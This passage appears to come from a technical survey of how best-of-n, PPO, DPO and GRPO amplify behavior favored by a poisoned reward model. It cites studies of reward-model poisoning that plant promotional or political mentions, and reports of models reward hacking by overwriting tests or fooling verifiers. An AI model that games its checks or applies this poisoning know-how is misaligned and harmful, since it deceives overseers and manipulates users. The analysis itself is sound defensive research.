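If each sample shows the behavior with probability p, the chance that at least one of n samples shows it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is about 15% for p = 0.01 and n = 16, and about 81% for p = 0.05 and n = 32. In best-of-n selection, this is the rate at which users see the behavior, whereas in GRPO the same formula gave the chance that a group contained anything for the bonus to reinforce.

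Best-of-n selection can return a response only if it appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times the response's reference probability. Selection therefore can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Sriraman and Block (2026) use this limit in their proofs in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*.

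Because of this limit, best-of-n amplifies rare behavior much less than the optimal policy under a weak KL penalty does. With p = 0.001, a one-point bonus and β = 0.1, the KL optimum shows the behavior 96% of the time, but best-of-16 shows it at most 1.6% of the time. Best-of-n needs at least 693 samples to raise that rate to 50%. If the behavior appears only once in a million responses, best-of-n needs about 693,000 samples, while the bonus needed for the KL optimum to reach 50% only doubles.

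The comparison reverses for tiny bonuses, which best-of-n amplifies more than the KL optimum does. If all clean scores tie, a bonus of 0.01 points multiplies the odds of a rare behavior by only 1.1 at the KL optimum, but best-of-16 makes that behavior almost 16 times as common.

### How far selection moves the output

Researchers usually calculate the KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference policy as

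ln n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when no two responses have the same score and each one is so unlikely that the n samples almost certainly all differ. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ.

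Long answers often meet this condition, but short ones may not. If there are two equally likely answers and one scores higher, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because selection can at most return the higher-scoring one every time, whereas the usual expression for the divergence keeps growing with n.

KL divergence also poorly predicts how common the target behavior can become. A policy allowed to diverge by 1.84 nats, roughly the divergence of best-of-16, could raise a behavior from 1% to 55%, but best-of-16 cannot raise it above 15%. Best-of-n can multiply a behavior's probability by at most n. A Rényi penalty of infinite order imposes the same kind of limit, which is much stricter than a KL limit for rare behavior.

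### When the bonus only sometimes wins

A bonus may not lift S above every other response. Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability of selecting a response y when no scores tie:

F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

F(y) is the chance that a random reference response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The same formula works for a group of responses with neighboring ranks.

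The table applies it to a behavior with p = 0.01. In the middle column, responses in S outscore all but the best 1% of the model's responses. In the last column, scores inside and outside S are normally distributed with the same spread, and the bonus equals one standard deviation. Computing this column requires averaging over the possible scores.

| n | S always wins | 1% of responses outscore S | Bonus of one standard deviation |
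|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 16 | 15% | 13% | 4% |
| 64 | 47% | 25% | 7% |
| 256 | 92% | 7% | 10% |

In the middle column, increasing n first amplifies the corruption and then removes it, because a large sample almost always contains one of the excellent responses that beat S. By n = 1,000 the behavior has nearly disappeared. An attacker therefore needs a bonus large enough to beat the best honest answers, not just typical ones.

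The last column shows how dilution can occur without any learning. A random response from S would beat a random ordinary response 76% of the time, so a pairwise test would find a clear preference. But in best-of-16 it has to beat 15 other responses, and users see the behavior only 4% of the time.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction in which the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring response is more likely than the others to be overrated, so true quality can rise with n and then fall. One remedy they study is soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n responses at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). As λ grows, this approaches ordinary best-of-n.

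Soft selection makes the size of the bonus matter again. If one of 16 otherwise equal responses has a bonus of 0.1 points and λ = 10, soft best-of-n picks it 15% of the time, while ordinary best-of-n always picks it. With a one-point bonus, soft best-of-n picks it 99.9% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues also present HedgeTune, an algorithm that sets n or λ using responses with both reward-model scores and true scores. If none of those responses come from prompts with the attacker's trigger, the tuning cannot account for the trigger's effect.

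### Training on the selected responses

Repeated best-of-n training adds a learning stage by fine-tuning the language model on the selected responses in each round, but the corrupted score already determines which responses the model learns from.

Suppose that S always wins and that each new model reproduces the selected responses perfectly. After t rounds, the rate is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^(n^t)

With p = 0.001 and n = 32, the share of selected responses that are corrupted rises to about 3% after one round, 64% after two and nearly 100% after three. It rises this fast because each round multiplies the effective number of samples by n. Three rounds use 96 samples per prompt but have the same effect as a single selection from 32³ = 32,768 samples. The n-fold limit on the increase applies to each round separately, so it soon offers little protection.

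Mixing original data into each round slows the spread. If half of the training data comes from the reference policy, the rate in this example rises from 0.1% to 1.6%, then 20%, then 50%, where it stays. Selection makes a rare behavior 32 times as common, so the original data would have to make up about 97% of each round to prevent the rapid growth altogether.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyze a softer version of this loop. In their example, an image generator offers several pictures, and the one a user picks later enters a training set. They assume that users choose each picture with probability proportional to exp(score). They prove that repeated training on only the chosen pictures converges to the highest-scoring pictures the original model could produce.

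When users choose from a very large number of pictures, t rounds produce the same policy as KL-regularized optimization with β = 1/t. By the earlier formula, a behavior with p = 0.001 and a one-point bonus would reach 13% after five rounds and 96% after ten. So even a moderate β gives little protection if developers reset the reference policy to the latest model after each round.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add malicious users who choose by a different reward. They show that the loop still improves the output for honest users if the two rewards are positively correlated among the model's outputs, but may not if the correlation is negative. Adding real data does not restore the guarantee.

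A small malicious group can have a large effect if honest users are indifferent. Suppose 5% of users always choose a response from S when they see one among 32, and the others choose at random. Responses from S, if rare at first, become about 2.5 times as common each round and eventually make up nearly all responses. If honest users instead score responses from S one point below the alternatives, their share levels off at about 7%.

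### Three rounds with a poisoned reward model

Baumgärtner and colleagues tested repeated best-of-n training on two datasets. SHP has 349,000 preference pairs based on Reddit votes, and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset has 44,000 pairs. They wanted the model to mention one of six targets (Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees or Shell) in either a positive or a negative tone, which made 24 cases across the two datasets.

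For each case, Google's PaLM 2 rewrote good replies to mention the target in the desired tone. Most of the poisoned pairs ranked such a reply above an ordinary rejected one. Others taught the reward model to penalize mentions in the wrong tone. Without these other pairs, the model learned to favor mentions of the target in any tone. Poisoned pairs made up 1% of the SHP data and 4.6% of the HH-RLHF data.

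Baumgärtner and colleagues also added poisoned replies to the supervised fine-tuning data, making up 5.1% of the examples for SHP and 2.3% for HH-RLHF. The language model was FLAN-T5 XXL (11 billion parameters), and the reward model was FLAN-T5 XL (3 billion). In each of three rounds, the language model generated 32 replies to every prompt and was trained on the highest-scoring ones.

The table shows eight of the cases. The reward-model column shows how often the poisoned reward model scored a PaLM 2 reply that included the target higher than the good reply it was based on. The later columns give the share of the language model's replies that mentioned the target in the intended tone.

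| Case | Reward model favors target | After fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, refugees, positive | 95.4% | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| HH-RLHF, Planned Parenthood, negative | 91.9% | 2.4% | 10.9% | 43.2% | 75.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Coca-Cola, negative | 71.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Pfizer, negative | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
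| SHP, Pfizer, positive | 94.6% | 29.8% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| SHP, refugees, positive | 91.7% | 8.1% | 25.0% | 29.9% | 33.9% |
| SHP, Coca-Cola, positive | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| SHP, Shell, negative | 91.6% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted a case as successful if the rate tended to rise and reached at least 10% after three rounds. By this standard, 18 of the 24 cases succeeded. Nine cases, all positive, ended above 95%, and five of the six failures were negative.

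The formula for perfect selection and imitation predicts that positive mentions of refugees would rise from 3.1% to about 64% after one round, but they rose to only 20%. The reward model favored the target in 95% of test pairs, but a reply must beat 31 others to be selected in best-of-32. The test pairs also used replies written by PaLM 2, and the language model's own mentions may have been clumsier and scored lower. Imperfect imitation during fine-tuning could also explain part of the gap.

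The paper reports success in all 12 cases where the fine-tuned model already mentioned the target in the right tone more than 5.3% of the time. Six of the other 12 cases also succeeded, including one that started at 0.8%, so a starting rate above 5.3% was not necessary.

The second threshold applies to how often the reward model favored the target in the test pairs. With one exception, attacks succeeded only if this rate was at least 82.8%. The exception was the negative Coca-Cola case on HH-RLHF, which succeeded at 71.4%. Three of the six failed attacks were also above the threshold. Both thresholds come from 24 runs with one language model and may not hold elsewhere.

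Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a target that the clean language model already mentions more than 5.3% of the time. They did not test this directly, because they poisoned the fine-tuning data in all 24 cases. Some cases succeeded from lower rates, which suggests that the requirement may be too strict. Even so, a clean model might mention some of these targets so rarely that best-of-n would have no responses containing them to select.

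To see how much the poisoned reward model contributed, they had a clean reward model rerank replies from the poisoned language models. After fine-tuning and after the first round, the clean model seldom chose replies with the target, although the poisoned one did. This suggests that the corrupted score, and not just the poisoned fine-tuning data, drove the early growth. The comparison is incomplete because they did not train on the clean model's choices.

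In later rounds, even the clean reward model selected replies with the target once most of the samples contained it. If 99.7% of replies mention the target, a sample of 32 has only a 9% chance of including one that does not. Replacing the reward model undoes the corruption in best-of-n selection, but not after repeated training has built it into the language model. Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend using separate sources for the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data.

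### Why coverage decides how large n has to be

A small n would limit the corruption, but it also limits the benefit of selection. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe this conflict using coverage, which measures how readily the reference policy produces the responses that a better policy π\* would give:

C = average over responses y from π\* of π\*(y) / π₀(y)

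A lower C means better coverage. If good responses make up 2% of the reference policy's output, and π\* produces only those responses in the same relative proportions, C is 50. Best-of-n then needs at least about 50 samples to find a good response reliably.

Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on ordinary reference responses, and R the highest possible reward. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, once n is large enough relative to C, best-of-n falls short of π\* in average true reward by at most about

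R · C / n + √(n · ε²)

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss really does grow this way, so the second term is not just an artifact of the proof.

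Their analysis covers reward errors in general, including a targeted bonus. If the bonus is the only error, ε² = p · b². With p = 0.001 and b = 1, ε² is 0.001, which would look negligible in an audit of ordinary responses. At n = 1,000, however, the second term equals 1, the full size of the bonus, and the selection formula gives a 63% chance that the user receives the target behavior.

How much of this risk a developer has to accept depends on coverage. Ignoring constants, the best n is (R · C / ε)^(2/3). With R = 1 and the same error, that is about 16 when C = 2, and best-of-16 shows the target behavior 1.6% of the time. When C = 50, the best n is about 136, and the rate is about 13%. The same corrupted reward model does more damage when good answers are rare, because the developer has to draw more samples to find them.

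Even with the best n, the guaranteed bound for best-of-n shrinks only with the cube root of ε², while the bound for the best possible method shrinks with the square root. When ε² is 0.001, these roots are 0.1 and about 0.03. The difference largely disappears for tasks with right-or-wrong answers, where a well-chosen n makes best-of-n nearly optimal.

### Selection that tolerates a large n

InferenceTimePessimism, the method that Huang, Block and colleagues propose, separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It aims to return each response with probability

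π₀(y) · max( 0, (r(y) − λ) / β )

The method first draws N responses and chooses the cutoff λ so that the second factor, the weight, averages 1. It then goes through sampled responses one at a time, accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. More samples make λ more accurate and an acceptance more likely, but they do not change the target distribution.

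This distribution is optimal under a chi-squared divergence penalty of strength β. Like higher-order Rényi divergences, the chi-squared divergence penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily than KL does. The weight rises linearly with the score instead of exponentially.

Suppose that all responses tie apart from a bonus b on S. As long as β is larger than p · b, the rate of the target behavior is

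q = p · ( 1 + (1 − p) · b / β )

With p = 0.001, b = 1 and β = 0.1, the behavior's rate rises to 1.1% and stays there no matter how many samples the developer draws, while under best-of-n it would approach 100%. A smaller bonus also has a smaller effect. But the protection depends on the behavior being rare. If it makes up 20% of the reference policy's output, every response returned with the same b and β shows the behavior.

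Huang, Block and colleagues compared best-of-n with the pessimistic method on math and multiple-choice questions, using four reward models, none of them deliberately corrupted. With Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the language model and the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on grade-school math by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, which was within the margin of error. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-n did as well as the pessimistic method or slightly better on that test. The setup gave the pessimistic method an advantage, because they chose its β for the best result but kept n fixed at 8,192.

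Sriraman and Block argue that average true reward is the wrong measure when people can only compare responses. They instead use win rate, which is how often a response beats one from the reference policy, and prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this measure up to a logarithmic factor. But a harmful answer given 1% of the time can lower the win rate by at most one percentage point, however harmful it is.

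They agree that too large an n can lead to reward hacking, and suggest picking at random from the top 1/M of the samples. No response then becomes more than about M times as likely, even with unlimited samples. With M = 16, a behavior that starts at 0.1% of responses stays at or below about 1.6%. But if a behavior starts at 10% and always ranks first, it fills the whole top sixteenth, so users see it every time, compared with 81% of the time under best-of-16.

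*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the level of caution for each prompt. It estimates how the scores are distributed near the top, then moves toward best-of-n when high scores are rare and toward the pessimistic rule when many responses score near the maximum. This method outperformed fixed rules in the paper's tests, but scores alone cannot distinguish a rare response with a corrupted bonus from the rare excellent answer that best-of-n is meant to find. Other methods therefore use additional information. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), for example, penalizes unfamiliar responses.

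## Which optimizer amplifies the same corrupted reward most?

The ranking depends on how far each optimizer is allowed to move the policy from the reference policy. When Hahm and colleagues ran three methods on one biased set of preferences, PPO and DPO made the unwanted behavior universal, while best-of-n only tripled its frequency. But PPO had almost no KL penalty, and best-of-n stopped at 16 samples. Other experiments give a different order when the methods move the policy equally far.

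### One set of preferences, three optimizers

The experiment with the keyword "AI" comes from a study by Hahm and colleagues of alignment tampering, their term for a language model biasing its own preference data, which can happen because developers build that data from the model's answers. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, had learned to use the keyword in helpful, safe answers and leave it out of unhelpful or harmful ones. The keyword appeared in 42.4% of answers when the prompt contained the trigger phrase "can you" and 11.8% when it didn't.

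This model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them, and the best and worst answers formed a preference pair. Only the preferred answer contained the keyword in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer contained it in 0.1%. Human annotators who judged about 1,000 prompts produced a similar split, 36.1% against 1.3%.

| Optimizer | Setting | Answers with the keyword before | Answers with the keyword after |
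|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | β = 0.001 | 19.4% | 100% |
| DPO | β = 0.1 | 19.4% | 100% |
| Best-of-n | n = 16 | 20% | 60% |

PPO and best-of-n used the same reward model, while DPO trained on the pairs directly. PPO and DPO both reached 100%, so the experiment does not show which amplifies the keyword more. Best-of-16 also raised the keyword's rate from 24.4% to 78.2% when the starting model was Llama-3.1-8B, and it amplified nine other biases, including brand promotion and political propaganda.

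If the keyword rate had started at 19.4% on every prompt, best-of-16 could have raised it to 97%. But only about a fifth of the prompts contained the trigger, and the keyword was much rarer on the rest. Accounting for this difference lowers the maximum to 89%. The remaining gap must come from further differences between prompts or from answers without the keyword that scored higher. PPO is less affected by such differences because training can spread the keyword to prompts where the model seldom used it.

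### How much of the rise came from the corrupted reward?

Even an uncorrupted reward model would have favored the keyword here, because the answers containing it were better. Hahm and colleagues tested this with four public reward models that were not trained on the biased data. Given two answers with similar content, these models scored the one without "AI" higher in 70% to 87% of cases. Yet best-of-n selection with each of them made the keyword more common. One of the four, Skywork-Reward, gave the starting model's answers an average score of −6.3 when they contained the keyword and −37.4 when they did not.

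The biased reward model gave sampled answers with the keyword an average of 6.57 points and the others −1.91, a gap of about 8.5 points. When the answers had similar content, the gap was only 0.61 points (5.84 against 5.23). By this rough estimate, the reward bonus b accounts for about a fourteenth of the push toward the keyword, and the quality of the answers accounts for the rest.

As expected, the effect of selection depended on how closely the keyword tracked quality. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better, best-of-16 raised its rate from 11.0% to 33.2%. When answers with and without the keyword were about equally good, selection did not make it more common. In that case, the keyword appeared only in the rejected answer in 9.2% of pairs and only in the chosen answer in 5.7%.

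Hahm and colleagues needed language models whose better answers were not also the biased ones, so that they could isolate the corrupted reward. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary conversations, then trained each with PPO against a reward model built from the biased preferences.

| Clean starting model | Keyword before PPO | Keyword after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.0% | 21.4% |
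| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.0% | 15.0% |

These increases are far smaller than the jump to 100%, and the corruption may not explain all of them. The study includes no PPO run with a clean reward for these models, but it does report best-of-n selection with a clean reward model. At n = 4, the keyword appeared in 15.6% of Qwen's answers and 17.6% of Llama's, both higher than the rates before PPO. Unless the two tests used different prompts, selecting good answers may by itself raise the keyword's rate by several points, and the corruption might not have contributed to Llama's increase to 15.0%. Qwen's increase is harder to explain this way, especially because the keyword became slightly rarer at larger n under the clean reward.

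However, the rates after PPO come from the checkpoint with the highest win rate, and the keyword may have been more common at other checkpoints. If the bonus and β were again about 0.6 points and 0.001, the penalty was too weak to matter, and the optimal policy would have used the keyword almost every time. The small increases would then reflect how far training had progressed, and a longer run could have amplified the keyword much more.

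In a final test, Hahm and colleagues mixed biased pairs, in which only the preferred answer contained the keyword, into an ordinary preference dataset at shares of 0%, 3% and 5%. Under best-of-n, amplification appeared at 5% and was about as strong as with the original biased dataset, which had eight times that share. The added pairs also contrast good answers with bad ones, so the reward model may have learned about quality as well as the keyword.

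### Why best-of-n fell short of perfect selection

Hahm and colleagues also trained a version of the starting model without a trigger. It used the keyword in about half of its answers to any prompt, which makes it a good test of the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n for perfect selection. The table compares the measured rates with that formula and with two possible explanations for the shortfall.

| n | Measured | Perfect selection | Perfect selection, but prompts differ | Prompts alike, but selection errs |
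|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% | 81.6% | 81.7% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| 16 | 97.2% | nearly 100% | 97.0% | 96.3% |

The first explanation is that p varies between prompts. Extra samples help little on prompts where the keyword is common, and often don't include it where it is rare. A prompt with p = 5% would yield the keyword only 56% of the time even under perfect best-of-16. The fourth column assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a standard way to describe varying probabilities, with an average of 45.4% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

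The other explanation is that some answers without the keyword score higher than those with it. The last column assumes normally distributed scores and a reward model that picks the answer with the keyword in 90% of mixed pairs. As n grows, the best of many answers with the keyword becomes harder to beat, so the rate still approaches 100%.

Each calculation takes its one adjustable number from the result at n = 2 and then comes within about two points of every other measurement. The overall rates are therefore not enough to tell which explanation is right. Sampling many answers to each prompt would settle the question by measuring p for each prompt.

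### The overoptimization curves

Most work comparing optimizers starts from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which measured how true quality changes as optimization continues. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in bulk, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models and used the large one to measure true reward.

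They expressed the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: true reward = d · (a − h · d)

PPO: true reward = d · (a − h · ln d)

The constants a and h, fitted separately for each method, describe the initial improvement and how quickly further optimization erodes it. For best-of-n, true reward peaks at d = a/(2h) and returns to its starting level at d = a/h, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. For PPO, it peaks at d = e^(a/h − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The best-of-n formula was chosen using results for n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results for n = 60,000. The PPO formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

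PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve true reward and to reduce it. Best-of-n's divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO builds each update on the last one, and without a KL penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, and conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods.

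The two methods looked much more alike when compared at the same score from the smaller reward model. PPO's true reward was lower at first but peaked higher.

For a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the smaller reward model's score but did not measurably raise the true reward, so it worked much like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

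Their curves describe average quality under ordinary reward errors, so they cannot show how common a targeted behavior becomes. In the PPO, DPO and best-of-n runs by Hahm and colleagues, answers won more comparisons as the keyword spread, so a quality curve would have shown only improvement.

### What later work changed

The same pattern appeared in methods without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a human-written one.

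For all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The PPO formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. With weak penalties, most runs peaked after a quarter of the training data and then declined. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

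Rafailov and colleagues also found that, for DPO and SLiC, how well a model ranked pairs of responses hardly predicted the quality of its own answers. This fits the poisoned DPO runs, which also showed a gap between ranking responses and writing them.

The finding about the KL penalty has held up in part. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning carries over to new contexts, used GRPO to train a model on programming tasks, and the model learned to exploit its grader in 49.8% of answers. The paper reports that a stronger KL penalty suppressed the cheating mainly by preventing useful learning, since accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. But a different regularizer reduced cheating to almost zero while keeping most of the accuracy gain. So limiting corruption need not sacrifice as much useful learning as early stopping does, even if a plain KL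 penalty often sacrifices that much.

### Equal distance, equal score or usual settings

An invented example shows how one experiment can support several rankings of optimizers. A company optimizes its cooking assistant against a corrupted reward model that favors an attacker's brand of olive oil. Before optimization, 2% of the assistant's answers name the brand.

| System | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in reward-model score | Answers naming the brand |
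|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 14% |
| PPO, early checkpoint | 1.8 | 0.7 | 4% |
| PPO, middle checkpoint | 12 | 2.0 | 14% |
| PPO, final checkpoint | 40 | 3.5 | 85% |

Best-of-16 amplifies the corruption more than PPO at equal KL divergence. The two methods tie at equal reward-model scores, and PPO amplifies the corruption far more if the company runs each method as it normally would. The first two comparisons follow the pattern Gao and colleagues found for quality, and the third resembles the result with the "AI" keyword.

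At equal KL divergence, best-of-n can amplify a behavior more than a real PPO run but less than the ideal policy that PPO is meant to approximate. In the main experiment by Hahm and colleagues, a policy could have used the keyword in every answer with an average KL divergence of about 1.9 nats, assuming equal rates within the triggered and untriggered groups. Best-of-16 has almost the same divergence but used the keyword in only 60% of answers.

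Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution and has an average reward and KL divergence close to the ideal policy's. Developers can use it to explore different strengths of optimization without training a new model each time. But two policies with nearly the same average reward and divergence can show a rare behavior at different rates, so a study of corruption has to measure how often the behavior occurs.

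Another option is to give each optimizer the same number of generated responses or reward-model queries. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a way to improve a policy after training a reward model, recommends comparing such methods with PPO using the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses. It treats DPO as a less direct comparison because DPO never uses the reward model. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of reward-model queries and found that iterative DPO amplified bold text and lists more than ordinary DPO did. But iterative DPO also replaced its reference policy every round. Their PPO runs showed the same pattern, but used an initial KL coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. The extra amplification may therefore come partly from weaker limits on how far the policy could move from its starting point, and not only from fresh samples.

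Best-of-n and PPO are hard to compare at equal compute, because best-of-n draws n responses for every answer a user receives, whereas PPO needs extra samples only during training. For a developer, it may be more useful to compare how often each method produces the target behavior at equal true improvement. That comparison does not favor a method that avoids corruption by barely changing the policy.

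### Where GRPO fits

No published experiment appears to compare PPO, GRPO and best-of-n on the same poisoned reward model. Sanderson and colleagues did not include GRPO in their poisoning experiments, but they cite an attack on it in decentralized training, where untrusted participants generate some of the responses. That attack corrupts the responses, not the reward. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) used the same poisoned feedback with two methods, but both were direct preference methods, DPO and KTO (which can learn from separate positive and negative ratings). The effects were comparable, and with DPO the planted content appeared in 5% of open-ended answers.

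The closest comparison is in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen models to answer questions about images, using a deliberately bad scoring rule that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase, 1 point for other responses containing certain apologetic words, and −1 for everything else, with deductions for long answers. They compared GRPO and DAPO with RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other responses in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation.

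A larger model judged whether each answer exploited the rule, for example by refusing a harmless request. It flagged 48% to 53% of answers after GRPO and 67% to 68% after RLOO, across models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% for the smallest model to 45.5% for the largest, slightly below GRPO's.

Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO held up better because it divides by the standard deviation, which dilutes extreme rewards. The arithmetic supports this for a large reward. When one of eight responses outscores seven that are tied, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, no matter how large its lead. If the other seven earn −1, RLOO gives it an advantage of 6 when it earns 5 points for the exact phrase, but only 2 when it earns 1 point for a near miss. RLOO therefore pushes three times as hard toward the exact phrase, while GRPO pushes equally toward both. The explanation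 is incomplete, however, because DAPO normally divides by the standard deviation too, yet it did as badly as RLOO on the smallest model.

The ranking could easily reverse if a poisoned reward model adds only a small bonus. If one response scores 0.1 points higher than the rest, its advantage is 0.1 under RLOO, far below its advantage under GRPO.

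## Does the corrupted part of the reward take over late in training?

A small reward bonus may have little effect while responses vary widely in quality, and more effect once most of them are good. Under this hypothesis, early updates mainly follow the large differences in clean score (the reward without the bonus). As training removes those differences, the bonus accounts for more of the remaining differences in reward. Published training curves do show models starting to exploit reward errors after a period of real improvement, but none shows that the model had first run out of ways to improve.

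### The arithmetic of a late takeover

Suppose 10% of the responses to a prompt show the target behavior and earn a 0.3-point bonus. The bonus adds b² · p(1 − p) = 0.3² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0081 to the score variance. The table compares this with different amounts of clean variance.

| Variance of clean scores | Share of total variance from the bonus |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 7.5% |
| 0.01 | 45% |
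| 0.001 | 89% |

These illustrative figures assume that the bonus is unrelated to clean quality and that the behavior stays at 10% while the clean variance falls. The first assumption fits a cooking assistant that names a brand of olive oil in otherwise good recipes, but it doesn't fit harmful compliance, because a harmful reply has a much lower clean score than a refusal, and that gap remains however much the other replies improve.

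The bonus can also account for a larger share of the variance without pushing the policy harder. In the two-outcome policy used earlier, if a method uses raw score differences, the push toward S is b · p(1 − p), or 0.027, whatever the clean variance is. The bonus then gains influence only because the competing push from clean scores weakens. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so with large groups the push rises from 0.027 at a clean variance of 1 to 0.20 at a clean variance of 0.01. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for GRPO than for Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division.

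### Errors that only tie with a correct answer

With a pass-or-fail checker, a wrong answer can at best score the same as a correct one, so the checker's errors give wrong answers no advantage once most answers are correct. The advantage is largest when the policy keeps failing. Clean scores barely vary in either case, but the errors can take over only when most answers are wrong.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when training against such a checker raises the reward while accuracy falls. Let a be the share of responses that the checker accepts and h the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, accuracy is a · (1 − h), and it falls while the reward rises if

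a · (rate of change of h) > (1 − h) · (rate of change of a)

For example, if a rises from 80% to 84% while h rises from 20% to 25%, the reward goes up by four points and accuracy drops from 64% to 63%.

Growth in wrong answers can also reinforce itself, because a larger h gives them more weight in the next update. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, accuracy improved when h started at 10%, rose and then fell when h started at 30%, and declined throughout when h started at 50%. The 30% case looks like a late takeover, but whether this pattern appears depends on how common the error was at the start.

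### What the training curves show

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (*LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to write logical rules that separate eastbound trains from westbound ones. The checker tested only whether each train in the example got the right label, so the model could also earn the reward by listing the trains. To measure true success, the researchers used a second checker that renamed the trains, which made such lists fail. The rewards from the two checkers stayed close until about step 250. After that, the training reward kept rising while the true reward leveled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale.

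True reward leveled off at the split, not before it. The model may have stopped learning honest solutions because it found the shortcut, or it may have turned to the shortcut because honest learning had stalled and nothing else raised its reward. Tests of finished models favor the second explanation, at least for hard problems. Helff and colleagues found 458 shortcuts in the harder half of their tasks and 40 in the easier half, across all the models they tested.

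In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the policy began exploiting errors in the reward while it could still have improved. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on math problems, without a KL penalty. A rule-based checker judged each answer first, and a small language model rechecked the answers it rejected. After the researchers fine-tuned the small model to judge more accurately, the policy learned to fool it with single symbols or gibberish. Training reward diverged from GPT-4o's judgments near step 450. The same verifier failed near step 400 on a second math dataset and near step 200 on general science questions.

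In a run that used a more robust model for the second check, the score on a hard math competition was still rising at step 550, and training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgments. Genuine improvement was therefore still possible at the point where the other run failed, although the two runs used different verifiers.

The clearest case of an error that fades and then returns comes from Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained two small models on medium and hard programming problems and let the models overwrite the tests. For about ten steps, many responses rewrote the tests but still failed, because the new tests included checks that the models' own programs could not pass. The models then mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any program passed. This pattern appeared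 in all five runs of each model, and one model, Phi-4-mini, ended up tampering with the tests in 99.9% of its responses. Before the models went back to tampering, their rate of honest success had stalled at a low level, unlike that of a model whose responses are mostly good.

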